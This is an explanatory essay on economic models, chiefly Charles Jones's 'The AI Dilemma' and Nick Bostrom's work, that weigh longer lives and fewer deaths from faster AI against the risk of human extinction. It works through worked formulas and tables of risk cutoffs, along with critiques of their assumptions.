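# Mortality reduction and life extension as benefits of faster AI

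## The question, the numbers and the terms

Economists and philosophers weigh longer lives and fewer deaths, among other benefits, against the dangers of developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) quickly. AI could speed up medical research enough to cure major diseases and perhaps slow ageing. The danger is existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's future. Economic models of the choice include only the chance that AI kills everyone. How much of that risk a society should accept depends heavily on which benefits it counts.

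In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) models a society that decides once whether to use an advanced AI. If it does, there is some chance that everyone dies immediately. If everyone survives, consumption per person grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The risk cutoff, δ\*, is the highest one-time probability of extinction at which the model still favours using the AI. With a common assumption about how fast extra consumption loses its value (γ = 2, explained below), the cutoff is 4.9%. If the AI also halves the yearly chance of dying, from 1% to 0.5%, and nothing else changes, the cutoff rises to 29.0%.

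The short explanation is that people who are already rich gain little from more consumption, whereas a longer life gives them more years to enjoy all of it. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones cautions that his results neither predict nor prescribe anything. The halving of mortality is a large assumption, equivalent to an average life of 200 years instead of 100.

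### How many people die, and of what

About 63 million people died in 2025, according to the United Nations figures that Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) update for Our World in Data in *How many people die and how many are born each year?* That is roughly 173,000 a day, or two every second, in a world of 8.2 billion people. There were 132 million births in the same year. The World Health Organization's total for 2023 is a little lower, at 61 million. The ten leading causes, prominent among them heart disease, stroke and lung disease, accounted for 33 million of those deaths, according to WHO's *The top 10 causes of death*.

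Most of these are diseases of old age, though the usual statistics do not show this directly. Noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease and cancer, caused 74% of all deaths in 2023, up from 58% in 2000, according to WHO estimates in *Public health round-up* (2026). Some noncommunicable diseases strike mainly in youth or middle age, so the 74% is not the share of deaths due to ageing. *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* (Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) sorts 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which each does most harm. It counts a disease as ageing-related if its burden keeps rising with age, as it does for ischaemic heart disease, chronic obstructive lung disease, type 2 diabetes, Parkinson's disease and dementia. Multiple sclerosis and cervical cancer are excluded because their burden peaks in later adulthood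 and then declines. The ageing-related group includes 48% of noncommunicable diseases, as well as COVID-19, which is an infection.

By this measure, ageing-related diseases account for most of the risk of death worldwide. Low-income countries are a partial exception. When early deaths count for more because they cut off more years of life, ageing-related diseases are no longer the greatest lifetime threat to a newborn there, and infections such as malaria and measles still matter a great deal. Ashwin and colleagues warn that their grouping is purely statistical and does not imply that these diseases share one biological cause or that medicine could slow their causes.

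### Roulette or surgery

Whether those 63 million deaths belong in the argument depends on how one pictures the choice. Several writers, including the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Russell, have compared developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to Russian roulette. With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, a player who pulls the trigger has a one-in-six chance of dying, and a player who puts the gun down is safe. If not building superintelligence is equally safe, even a small risk from building it looks reckless.

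In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison and proposes one with a patient who has advanced coronary artery disease and is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but gradually rising daily risk of a fatal cardiac event. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but a patient who survives it gains many years in better health. The right decision depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much they care about later years, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available if they wait. Bostrom thinks people alive today are in a similar position, because without superintelligence about 170,000 of them die every day and the rest will die within decades.

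This describes an individual's situation accurately, since everyone now living will die of something, but it fits humanity as a whole less well. Humanity has twice as many births as deaths, so it does not have a fatal illness. Bostrom would answer that it faces other existential risks, which he expects to grow as powerful technologies besides AI appear. A failed operation also kills one person, who agreed to it, whereas a failed superintelligence would kill people who never agreed and prevent every later generation from being born.

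Jones's model leaves out this last difference. It treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's odds are the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people instinctively see the two as different, and that a model that reflected this could have lower cutoffs.

The timescale also differs. The heart patient has months to live, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left by Bostrom's rounded figure, so most people would lose less by waiting for a better surgeon than the analogy suggests. Someone who is 85 or gravely ill would lose about as much. The patient in the story also has only one treatment available. If ordinary medicine, or a safer kind of AI, could treat the same diseases, there would be a third option that neither picture includes.

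### Mortality and life expectancy

The mortality rate, m, is the chance of dying in a given year. If it stays constant throughout life, life expectancy is 1/m years. Similarly, the chance of rolling a six with a die is 1/6, so it takes six throws on average to get one. Someone with a 1% chance of dying each year lives 100 years on average, and someone with a 0.5% chance lives 200.

Real mortality rises steeply later in life. By the figures Bostrom uses, it is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year among healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries. A constant rate would mean that nobody ages, so an 80-year-old could expect as many further years as a 20-year-old. Estimating life expectancy as 1/m also fails for the world population. Sixty-three million deaths among 8.2 billion people is a mortality rate of about 0.77%, which implies a life of 130 years. Actual life expectancy at birth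 was 73.3 years in 2023, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). The estimate is too high because the world has so many young people, who rarely die, that the overall death rate understates the risk a person faces over a whole life. Economists accept these distortions because 1/m keeps the mathematics simple.

### Consumption and wellbeing

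Marginal utility is the extra wellbeing from one more unit of something, such as a dollar of consumption or a year of life. The marginal utility of consumption falls as people get richer, so an extra $1,000 adds more wellbeing for someone who lives on $2,000 a year than for someone who lives on $200,000.

CRRA (constant relative risk aversion) utility is the standard formula for this. A single number, γ, sets how fast extra consumption loses value. If a person's consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3. A higher γ also means more aversion to risk, because people who gain little from extra consumption have little reason to gamble for it.

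When γ is above 1, CRRA utility is bounded, which means that wellbeing per year has an upper limit however much consumption rises. In an example using Jones's settings, γ is 2, present American consumption counts as 1, and death has a value of zero. Wellbeing per year is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. The average American today is at 6. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and it approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. When γ is exactly 1, there is no upper limit, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing.

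### The price of a year of life

The starting value of 6 in that example is based on other economists' estimates of what people pay for safety, drawn from everyday decisions about small risks. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is the value of a statistical life, or VSL, and $10 million is about the figure used in American policy. Jones divides it by the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old might have left, which gives $250,000 for each year of life. Consumption per person in the United States is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

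Health economists use the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, to weight years of life by how healthy they are. Ten years in a state of health that they rate at 0.8 count as eight QALYs. The adjustment matters because people spend a good part of their lives in poor health. Global Issues puts healthy life expectancy worldwide at 62.8 years in 2023, more than ten years below life expectancy. A treatment that kept old people well without extending their lives would produce QALYs but leave m unchanged.

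The discount rate is the yearly rate at which future wellbeing gets less weight than present wellbeing. At 1%, a year of life a century from now counts for about 37% of a year lived today, and at 3%, about 5%. Most of the benefit of a very long life comes late, so a high discount rate can remove much of it. Bostrom points out that the rate should not also include the chance of dying before the benefit arrives, because the mortality rate already covers that.

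Bostrom and Jones also differ on whose years to count. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, on which only effects on people who already exist matter. He therefore counts the loss from extinction as the remaining years of about eight billion people and excludes later generations. Jones adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive at each future date, including people not yet born.

### General and narrow AI

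General AI can do most of the intellectual work that people do, and superintelligence is far more capable than that. Narrow AI handles one field or task, such as predicting the structures of proteins. In the models, the danger comes from the more general and powerful kind, and a society that uses it gets the growth, the medicine and the risk together. Jones combines them because he thinks that an AI capable of transforming living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. That is plausible for growth of 10% a year across a whole economy, but less obvious for medicine, where some of the progress might come from narrow AI.

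### What each kind of evidence can settle

The claim that longer lives justify taking a larger risk has several parts, and no single method tests all of them. Growth models show how a conclusion follows from its assumptions. An economist can use them to work out why the cutoff rises sharply when mortality falls, how far it drops again if the medical gain is small or slow to arrive, and whether a society that grows richer and longer-lived should want slower growth. They can't show whether AI will reduce mortality. Life-expectancy calculations such as Bostrom's, which set consumption aside and compare the years that people now alive could expect with and without superintelligence, can't show this either.

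Estimates of the value of a life-year come from studies of wages and prices. The extra pay people accept for a dangerous job indicates how they trade money against risk, but these risks are tiny, and a figure that holds for a 1 in 100,000 chance of death may not hold for a 1 in 4 chance.

The medical assumption needs other evidence. Clinical trials and records of use can establish only what AI has done for patients so far, so the best available guide to what a far more capable system would do is expert forecasts of deaths and life expectancy. Forecasts are also needed to estimate deaths from delay, meaning those that earlier AI-enabled medicine would have prevented and later medicine does not. Multiplying 63 million by the length of a delay gives only an upper limit, because no treatment reaches everyone at once or prevents every kind of death.

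Even an accurate count of those deaths would not settle whether the people who slow AI down are responsible for them, which is a moral question. The record of narrow scientific AI is evidence about how much of the medical gain a society could have without taking the gamble.

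## Why longer lives raise the acceptable risk in growth models

Jones first works out how much risk extra consumption alone can justify, before adding mortality. In the first of his two models, a society turns on an advanced AI and chooses how many years to run it. Each year raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. To simplify the math, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that, if people survive, they consume at the new level permanently.

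The society should keep running the AI as long as another year of growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. Let g be yearly growth, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI brings a gain of g and an expected loss of δ × v, so the society should stop when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 in this example. In the United States today, v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them and each year of life is better.

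How fast v rises depends on γ. When γ is 1, consumption must grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years of running the AI and carries a total extinction risk of one in three. When γ is 2, v reaches 10 after consumption has grown by only 57%, so the society turns the AI off after 4.5 years and a total risk of 4%. When γ is 3, it stops after 2.4 years and a risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below v's current value of 6, and the society should never turn the AI on in any of the three cases. Jones says he made up both yearly risks, only as illustrations.

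This first model assumes no growth without AI, which makes the gamble look better than it is. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024), a commentary on Jones's paper, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year once the AI is off and spreads the risk over time. With γ at 1.01, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

### Adding mortality

Jones's second model allows for ordinary growth from the start. It also replaces the choice of how long to run the AI with a single decision to use it permanently or never. All the risk comes on the first day, so Jones can solve for the largest risk worth taking, the cutoff δ\*, without having to guess how large the actual risk is.

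He starts with a person's wellbeing in one year, u, at consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The second term is the standard CRRA formula, which is negative when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, it is −1/c. Jones gives death a value of zero, so without the constant ū everyone alive would be worse off than dead, and extinction would count as an improvement. He sets ū to match today's v of 6, so ū is 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3. The negative term shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so wellbeing can never exceed ū.

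Next he adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive at every future date. The population grows at the birth rate b minus the mortality rate m, and wellbeing further in the future counts for less, at a discount rate of ρ a year. Taken together, these mean that the weight on each later year shrinks at a rate of ρ − b + m. Meanwhile consumption grows at rate g, which brings people closer to the ceiling. With today's population and consumption both set to 1, the total is

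U(g, m) = ū / (ρ − b + m) − [1 / (γ − 1)] × 1 / (ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g)

The first part is what total wellbeing would be if everyone lived at the ceiling from the first day. The second part subtracts the wellbeing people miss while their consumption is still rising.

Finally, Jones imagines a social planner, economists' name for a decision-maker who tries to make total wellbeing as large as possible. Without AI, growth is g₀ and mortality m₀. With it they are g_AI and m_AI, but only if everyone survives the first day, which has a probability of 1 − δ. Extinction adds nothing to the total, so the planner uses the AI if

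U(g₀, m₀) < (1 − δ) × U(g_AI, m_AI)

The cutoff is the value of δ at which the two sides are equal:

δ\* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀) / U(g_AI, m_AI)

If the future with AI is worth twice as much as the future without it, the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. If it is worth 5% more, the limit is a little under 5%.

### The calculation for γ = 2

Jones sets ρ − b at 1%. Without AI, growth is 2% and mortality is 1%, so the ceiling part of the formula is 7/0.02 = 350 and the shortfall is 1/0.04 = 25. The future without AI is therefore worth 350 − 25 = 325. The units cancel when one total is divided by another. The other cases follow the same steps.

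| Growth | Mortality | Ceiling part | Shortfall | Total, U | Cutoff, δ\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no AI) | 1% | 350 | 25 | 325 | – |
| 10% | 1% | 350 | 8.3 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 466.7 | 28.6 | 438.1 | 25.8% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 466.7 | 8.7 | 458.0 | 29.0% |

Under Jones's formula, halving mortality justifies a risk of 25.8% even if growth stays ordinary. Raising growth to 10% as well adds only about three percentage points. Jones does not report the case with ordinary growth, but it follows from his formula.

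As the columns show, faster growth can only reduce the shortfall, which starts at 25 out of 350, so it can add at most 25 to the total. Lower mortality raises the ceiling part by a third, from 350 to 466.7, because more people are alive in each later year to enjoy an already high level of wellbeing.

Jones also runs the calculation for an immediate singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite on the first day. All his cutoffs are below.

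| γ | 10% growth, mortality 1% | 10% growth, mortality 0.5% | Infinite consumption, mortality 1% | Infinite consumption, mortality 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

### The ceiling on consumption gains

In the rows for γ = 2 and γ = 3, infinite consumption justifies hardly more risk than growth of 10% a year. For a singularity that leaves mortality unchanged, Jones's formula reduces to two fractions:

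δ\* = 1 / [1 + (γ − 1)v] × 1 / [1 + (γ − 1)g₀ / (ρ − b + m)]

At γ = 2, the first fraction is 1/7 because the average American is at 6 on a scale with a maximum of 7, so infinite consumption would add one-seventh of the maximum. The second fraction is 1/2 because ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of that improvement anyway, after discounting later years. Their product is 7.1%. At γ = 3, the fractions are 1/13 and 1/3, and their product is 2.6%.

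The top row differs so much because utility at γ = 1.01 has a ceiling of 106, and people today are at 6. Even a million times today's consumption would raise it only to about 19. With so much utility left to gain, consumption alone justifies a risk of 35%, and a singularity justifies a risk of 93%. When γ is 1 or lower, utility has no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1.

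Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner get far lower cutoffs from a similar model without medical gains. As Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate, a planner with a discount rate of 3% who expects AI to bring growth of 30% a year would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction if γ is 1. At γ = 1.5 the planner would accept 0.28%, and at γ = 2 about 0.001%. (At one point their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table has a probability of 0.0028.)

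Most of the difference from Jones comes from the assumed starting level of consumption. Growiec and Prettner give life at bare subsistence a value of zero, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. This puts people so close to the upper limit on utility that more growth adds almost nothing. It also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption at γ = 1.5, and about 47,000 years at γ = 2. Jones's figure of 6 years comes from estimates of what Americans pay for safety. Unless those estimates are wrong by a factor of 70 or more, the near-zero cutoffs are of little use in judging how cautious a real society should be. For a γ of 2 or 3, Jones's cutoffs of a few per cent are a better guide to how much risk consumption gains alone can justify.

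The case for a ceiling is open to dispute. Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ above 1 because most estimates of how people handle risk and saving fall there. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cites evidence that suggests a lower value. In the standard formula, someone whose income is 1% higher should be willing to pay about γ + 1/v per cent more for the same reduction in their risk of death. With γ at 2 and v at 6, that is a little over 2%. The studies Lashkari cites estimate the increase at 0.5% to 1%, which implies a γ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

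If γ is that low, growth alone justifies the gamble. At γ = 0.8, growth of 10% a year makes total wellbeing infinite in Jones's formula, so his planner would accept any risk short of certainty, with or without new medicine. Few people would accept that conclusion. The conflict may mean that these models use γ to represent too many things, since it determines how people spread consumption over their lives, how they feel about gambles, and how the value of life changes with income. Growiec and Prettner doubt that we can infer much about humanity's willingness to risk extinction from a person's willingness to even out consumption over time.

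The ceiling ū may also rise over time, as new products improve the best life that money can buy. Houlden credits the economist Philip Trammell with observing that an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics or a telephone, because nobody had invented them. If the ceiling does rise, an AI that sped up invention would be worth more than Jones's formula implies, even if it did nothing for mortality. It is hard to say how much more, since nobody has measured the ceiling.

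### Lives against lives

The ceiling does not apply to longer lives because, as Jones puts it, mortality reductions are "in the same units" as existential risk. In the model, a year of life gained from better medicine has the same value as a year lost to extinction. Both are worth u(c) at any level of consumption c, so the planner can compare them directly. Extra consumption must first be converted into wellbeing, and it adds less wellbeing the richer people are. Notes on Jones's May 2023 lecture to Markus' Academy, an online series run from Princeton, describe the new trade-off as "lives vs lives" and the old one as "lives vs consumption".

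The first model shows this most simply. If AI carries a yearly extinction risk of δ and people also die of ordinary causes at a rate of m, a person's chance of being alive after T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), which depends only on the sum δ + m. Suppose that ordinary mortality is 1% a year, and that AI halves it but adds an extinction risk of 0.5% a year. Everyone's chance of surviving any given number of years is then unchanged, and any growth is a bonus. In slides on a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) says that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and that only the total risk matters.

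In the second model, the extinction risk comes all at once while the medical benefit is spread over many years, so the planner compares them by counting discounted years of life. Someone with a 1% yearly chance of dying expects 100 more years of life. If they discount the future at 1% a year, those years are worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years lived now. Halving mortality to 0.5% raises life expectancy to 200 years, which is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005) = 66.7. A 75% chance of 66.7 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so if only years matter, the person should accept a risk of death of up to 25% in exchange for the lower mortality.

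That calculation leaves out future generations and concern for other people, so a purely selfish person who expected these benefits and discounted at this rate would make the same choice. One reason to take the result seriously is that it does not depend on an unusual moral theory.

In Jones's own formula, the birth rate and the mortality rate appear only as a difference, b − m, so the formula does not distinguish between longer lives and additional lives. An AI that raised the birth rate by half a percentage point and left mortality unchanged would raise the cutoff just as much as one that cut mortality by half a percentage point, because in both cases the population grows faster and there is more wellbeing to add up. But many people who would accept some danger to avoid dying of cancer would not accept the same danger so that more people could be born.

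Houlden shows that if the population grows while the AI is running, the first model subtracts the population growth rate from the extinction risk, so 1% yearly growth cancels a 1% yearly risk. If the growth rate exceeds the yearly risk, running the AI for another year is always worth it. A planner who reasons this way would bet humanity's existence on a coin toss if winning slightly more than doubled total wellbeing, and would repeat the bet after each win until extinction was practically certain.

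The same feature affects the individual case, though less strongly. Jones assumes that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, but that a person's 150th year is worth as much as their 50th, apart from discounting. His result depends mostly on this difference. Valuing the years equally is a reasonable starting point, since someone in good health at 150 would presumably want to go on living about as much as anyone else does. But a person could also value a first century more than a second, and refuse a one-in-four chance of losing the first to gain the second. The CRRA formula accounts for that kind of caution about money but not about years of life.

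### Why a higher value of life does not remove the result

If Jones has set the value of life too low, raising it would make the planner more cautious about risking extinction for gains in consumption. It would not necessarily do so for gains in life expectancy, because a higher value of life applies to the years medicine would add as well as the years extinction would take away.

As v becomes very large, the shortfall from the ceiling stops mattering, and so does growth. All that remains of Jones's formula is the ratio of discounted years:

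δ\* → 1 − (ρ − b + m_AI) / (ρ − b + m₀) = 1 − 0.015/0.02 = 25%

Varying how rich the society is at the start shows the cutoff approaching this limit. A richer society places a higher value on a year of life, a pattern that Robert Hall and Jones used in 2007 to explain rising health spending. With γ = 2 and everything else as before, Jones's formula gives the following cutoffs.

| Starting consumption (US today = 1) | Value of a life-year, in years of consumption | Cutoff, growth only | Cutoff, growth and halved mortality |
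|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 10.0% | 33.2% |
| 1 | 6 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 13 | 2.4% | 27.0% |
| 10 | 69 | 0.5% | 25.4% |
| No limit | No limit | 0% | 25.0% |

For a society ten times as rich as the United States, growth alone is worth almost no risk. If AI also brings medical advances, however, the highest acceptable risk is barely different from that for the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, slides for a talk at the International Monetary Fund, Jones (2025) remarks that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but that people do need more years to enjoy their already high living standards.

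The top row shows that societies, and people within them, would disagree about the gamble even if they agreed on the facts. Poorer people and people with a low γ gain more from growth, so they have reason to accept more risk for it. In the SIEPR article, Jones worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person and may take gambles that others would refuse. Medical benefits narrow the disagreement between rich and poor, who all accept a risk between 25% and a third in this table, but only if they expect the same medical benefit.

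The limit also matters for models that leave medicine out. Growiec and Prettner place people almost at the ceiling, where more consumption justifies practically no risk. If their planner also expected AI to halve mortality, and used Jones's discount rate and mortality rates, the acceptable risk would rise from almost nothing to about 25%. The more firmly someone believes that the rich world already has enough consumption, the more the risk they should accept depends on what AI will do for health.

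The 25% figure depends on assuming a discount rate of 1% and a fall in mortality from 1% to 0.5%. In another of Jones's examples, a fixed number of people are born each year and live for a fixed number of years, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the length of life then doubles total wellbeing, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 50%. Discounting at 1% halves that limit to 25%, because most of the added years lie far in the future.

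### The published version

The figures so far come from the November 2023 working paper. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final article, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), a year later. The question in its abstract is the same and worded almost identically, and Growiec and Prettner quote the published text as still containing the claim that "consumption gains have sharply diminishing returns and life becomes increasingly valuable".

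The published headline numbers are close to those in the working paper but not identical. Jones's August 2025 summary of the published findings gives a cutoff of 33% for log utility (γ = 1), "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3, and about 25% when AI also halves mortality. The working paper has 4.9% for growth alone at γ = 2, so that one figure has fallen by more than half.

A change in the model probably explains it. In April 2024 Houlden described a revised version in which the planner values each person's whole life and then adds up these values by date of birth. People discount their own future years at one rate, and the planner discounts later generations at a separate rate. If the number of births stays constant, both rates are 1%, and everything else is as in the working paper, a calculation along these lines gives the following cutoffs, which fit Jones's later summary well.

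| γ | Working paper, growth only | Lifetime version, growth only | Working paper, halved mortality | Lifetime version, halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 2.2% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 26.5% | 25.4% |

In the lifetime version, growth justifies less risk because more of the weight falls on people born later, who would be rich anyway after decades of ordinary growth. The medical result hardly changes, and it no longer depends on treating births and avoided deaths as interchangeable, because the benefit now comes from each person's own longer life. When the value of life is very high, the cutoff again approaches 25%, whatever discount rate the planner applies to later generations, so Jones says the result holds even if that rate falls to zero. In the working paper, by contrast, very low discounting pushes the cutoff above 90%.

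Jones writes in the working paper that an exact answer would need quantities nobody can measure precisely, and that he built the models to show which forces matter. The main contrast remains after the revision. When γ is 2 or 3, growth of 10% a year justifies a risk of no more than 5%, and also doubling life expectancy raises the limit to between 25% and 30%.

### When extinction is worse than many deaths

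The argument from equal units assumes that extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths it consists of. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals.

Growiec and Prettner offer a reason why, in Jones's terms, a year of life lost to extinction might be worse than a year lost to heart disease. People can partly insure against their own death by having children who outlive them, but this doesn't work against extinction, because the children die too. They cite evolutionary research which finds that natural selection should favor stronger avoidance of a risk that strikes everyone together than of an equal risk that strikes people separately. A parent may therefore rationally accept a 10% chance of dying in an operation but refuse a 10% chance that the whole family dies.

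It is easy to see what this would do to the cutoff. Take the case with γ = 2, 10% growth and halved mortality, and add a further loss, L, that occurs only if humanity dies out. It could stand for the end of families, cultures and projects that outlive their members, or for anything else that people value beyond their own years. The cutoff becomes

δ\* = (458 − 325) / (458 + L)

With L at zero, the cutoff is the original 29%. If L equals 325, the whole value of the future without AI, the cutoff falls to 17%. If L is ten times that, the cutoff is 3.6%, lower than the 4.9% that Jones's planner would accept for growth alone with L at zero. Longer lives still raise the acceptable risk at any value of L, because they make the good outcome better. But someone who assigns extinction that larger loss can accept Jones's entire medical assumption and still reject a 5% risk of extinction.

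## How the answer changes with the size and timing of the gain

Jones assumes that AI halves everyone's mortality rate on the day society adopts it, that the rate never rises again, and that people keep having children at the same rate. The cutoff of 29% (for γ = 2 and growth of 10% a year) depends on these assumptions. He reports only a few variations, but his formula makes others easy to calculate.

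### A smaller gain

Suppose AI cuts mortality by a tenth, from 1% a year to 0.9%. At today's death rates that would mean about six million fewer deaths a year. Jones does not report this case. In his formula the ceiling part is 7/(0.01 + 0.009) = 368.4 and the shortfall is 1/(0.01 + 0.009 + 0.10) = 8.4, so the future with AI is worth 360.0. The future without it is still worth 325, and the cutoff is

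δ\* = 1 − 325/360.0 = 9.7%

Growth alone already justifies 4.9%, so this medicine adds a little under five percentage points, whereas halving mortality adds 24.

Even a true halving of mortality might be worth far less than the model implies, because people age. An adult's chance of dying roughly doubles every eight years, so halving it at every age would be like making everyone eight years younger. That would add about eight years to the average life, compared with a hundred in the model. If later years are discounted at 1%, eight more years justify a risk of about 6% for a newborn who would otherwise live to 80, and about 14% for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. The model's figure is 25%. To get the model's result, medicine would have to stop most of the rise in mortality with age, which is much harder than halving the number of deaths in a given year.

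### A later gain, or one that only some people get

New treatments take time to invent, test and distribute. Suppose growth rises to 10% immediately, but mortality stays at 1% for 30 years and then halves. Jones does not report this case either, but the answer takes three steps to calculate.

1. With faster growth and unchanged mortality, the future is worth 341.7.
2. Each year's wellbeing counts for 2% less than the year before (1% for discounting net of births and 1% for mortality), so the weight on everything after year 30 starts at e^(−0.02 × 30) = 0.549. The ceiling part from then on is worth 0.549 × 350 = 192.1 at the old mortality rate and 0.549 × 466.7 = 256.1 at the new one, a gain of 64.0.
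3. The future with AI is therefore worth 341.7 + 64.0 = 405.7, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/405.7 = 19.9%.

The same method gives the cutoffs for other sizes and delays, with γ = 2 and growth of 10% from the first day.

| Fall in mortality | Life expectancy in the model | Gain at once | Gain after 30 years | Gain after 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 years | 9.7% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| 25% | 133 years | 17.0% | 11.9% | 8.9% |
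| 50% | 200 years | 29.0% | 19.9% | 13.7% |
| 90% | 1,000 years | 48.2% | 34.8% | 24.1% |

A very large gain can justify a big risk even if it arrives late, while a modest gain justifies little more risk than economic growth does, even if it arrives immediately. Estimating the size and timing of the gain requires medical evidence and expert forecasts.

Age groups have conflicting interests that these averages don't show. In the model, the risk of dying doesn't rise with age, so 74% of the people alive at the start are still alive 30 years later, whether they started at 20 or at 70. In reality, few 70-year-olds would live long enough to benefit. If they care only about their own lives, they have no more reason to accept the risk than if AI offered only growth.

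Unequal access also lowers the cutoff. If everyone gets the growth but only half of the population gets the medicine, the formula gives an average cutoff of 18.7%. The half with the medicine would accept a 29% risk and the half without it 4.9%, so a planner who accepted the average cutoff would expose the second group to almost four times the risk they would accept. A temporary gain lowers the cutoff too. If mortality returned to 1% after 50 years, for example because of resistant infections, the cutoff would be 19.3%.

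### Less discounting

The result also depends on how much people discount their own future. In the revised version of the model that Houlden describes, the cutoff for a very rich society is

δ\* = 1 − (ρ + m_AI) / (ρ + m₀)

where ρ is now the rate at which people discount their own later years. When mortality halves from 1% to 0.5%, a personal discount rate of 1% gives 25%, as before. A rate of 3% gives 12.5%, and no discounting at all gives 50%.

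The working paper gives different results because it uses the same rate for a person's own later years and for later generations. Jones tries a lower rate, setting ρ − b to −0.45% instead of 1%, for a singularity that makes consumption infinite on the first day. The cutoff then rises to 91.2% with halved mortality, but falls to 3.1% without the medical gain. The first and third rows below are his results for γ = 2, and the others follow from his formula.

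| Discount rate minus birth rate, ρ − b | Cutoff, singularity only | Cutoff, singularity and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 0% | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| −0.5% | 2.9% | 100% |

The middle column falls because ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually make people almost as well off as the singularity does. A planner who gives more weight to the distant future cares less about reaching that level of well-being early and more about whether humanity survives.

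The last column rises because lower mortality slows the rate at which the value of later years shrinks. At −0.45%, that value shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI (−0.45% plus mortality of 1%) and by 0.05% with AI. The ceiling part therefore grows elevenfold, from 7/0.0055 = 1,273 to 7/0.0005 = 14,000. At −0.5%, the value of later years would not shrink with AI, so the total would be infinite and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones chose −0.45% to keep the total finite, but a slightly different rate this close to −0.5% would have given a very different number from 91%.

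Suppose the birth rate is 1% a year and the planner discounts at 0.55% a year. The population stays constant without AI, but with AI it grows by 0.5% a year for ever, reaching about 150 times its present size, or 1.2 trillion people, after a thousand years. With AI, 61% of the value of the future comes from more than a thousand years from now, compared with 0.4% without AI. Hardly any of the extra value comes from longer lives for people who are alive today.

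Setting the birth rate to zero in the formula separates the two by leaving out everyone not yet born. With a discount rate of 1% and growth of 10%, the cutoff is still 29%. If people now alive do not discount at all, it rises to 52%, the highest it can go without giving later years more weight than earlier ones. A cutoff above 52% has to come from additional people.

Growiec and Prettner leave out medical gains, but they note that their discount rate can be read as already net of population growth. On that reading, halving mortality would lower the rate by half a percentage point in the future with AI. In their example with γ = 1.5, this change alone would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 17%.

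### Longer lives or more people

Birth rates have fallen in most countries as people have lived longer, and they might fall further if people lived to 200. In the working paper's formula, birth and mortality rates matter only through their difference, b − m. If the birth rate fell by the same half a percentage point as the mortality rate, the cutoff would return to 4.9%, its value with no medical gain. The population would be the same size as without AI, because each person would live twice as long but half as many people would ever live. A planner who adds up wellbeing year by year would therefore see no difference.

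Jones acknowledges that the constant birth rate may look suspicious. He argues that it is unimportant, using his steady-state example, in which nobody discounts the future and doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%. With 100 million births a year, doubling lifespans from 100 to 200 years would double the population in that example from 10 billion to 20 billion.

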